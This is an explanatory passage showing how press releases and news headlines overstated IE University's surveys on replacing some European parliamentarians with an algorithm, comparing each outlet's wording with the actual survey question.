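### How the headline grew

IE University was the first to change the claim. The key findings of its 2021 report mention support for replacing parliamentarians with algorithms, but omit the reduction in the number of parliamentarians and the algorithm's purpose. The title of its press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, changes the claim further. It describes people who were "somewhat in favour" as wanting the change, refers to MPs in general instead of some seats, and calls the algorithm a robot.

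The technology site Lowyat embedded the university's own tweet in *Most Europeans Favour Replacing Lawmakers With Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The tweet was more precise than that headline because it mentioned reducing the number of parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm, both of which the headline left out.

CNBC's story accurately began by saying that Europeans would like to see "some" of their members of parliament replaced. It described most of the survey question but left out the promise to maximise people's interests, so readers couldn't know that the question promised a benefit. Other outlets then based their stories on CNBC's. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) appeared the same day, and the Greek site Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms* cites CNBC.

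The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) made the broadest version of the claim. It expanded the claim from parliament to the whole government and described all 2,769 respondents as Europeans, although some were in China and the United States. The article sensibly suggested that the survey revealed more about people's views of politicians than of AI. Most of the article argued against an AI parliament, warning about bias and unexplained decisions. Those objections are reasonable, but respondents had supported a smaller change.

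The 2019 result had gone through the same process. The question hadn't mentioned politicians, but IE University announced that one in four Europeans favoured AI making policy decisions "over politicians". The headline of Landi (2019), *A quarter of Europeans trust AI more than politicians*, turned the preference into trust, and the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) turned it into a question about competence. People can favour an AI because they are angry with a government, without trusting the AI or expecting it to govern well.

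*Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*, the 2024 announcement by IE University's partner for that edition, Apolitical, kept the survey's wording but led with the figure for young people. One in three young Europeans would trust an app to vote for them, compared with one in five Europeans of all ages and 8.8% of those over 65.

An accurate headline in 2021 would have been "Europeans split evenly on giving some MPs' seats to an algorithm", but it would probably have reached fewer people.
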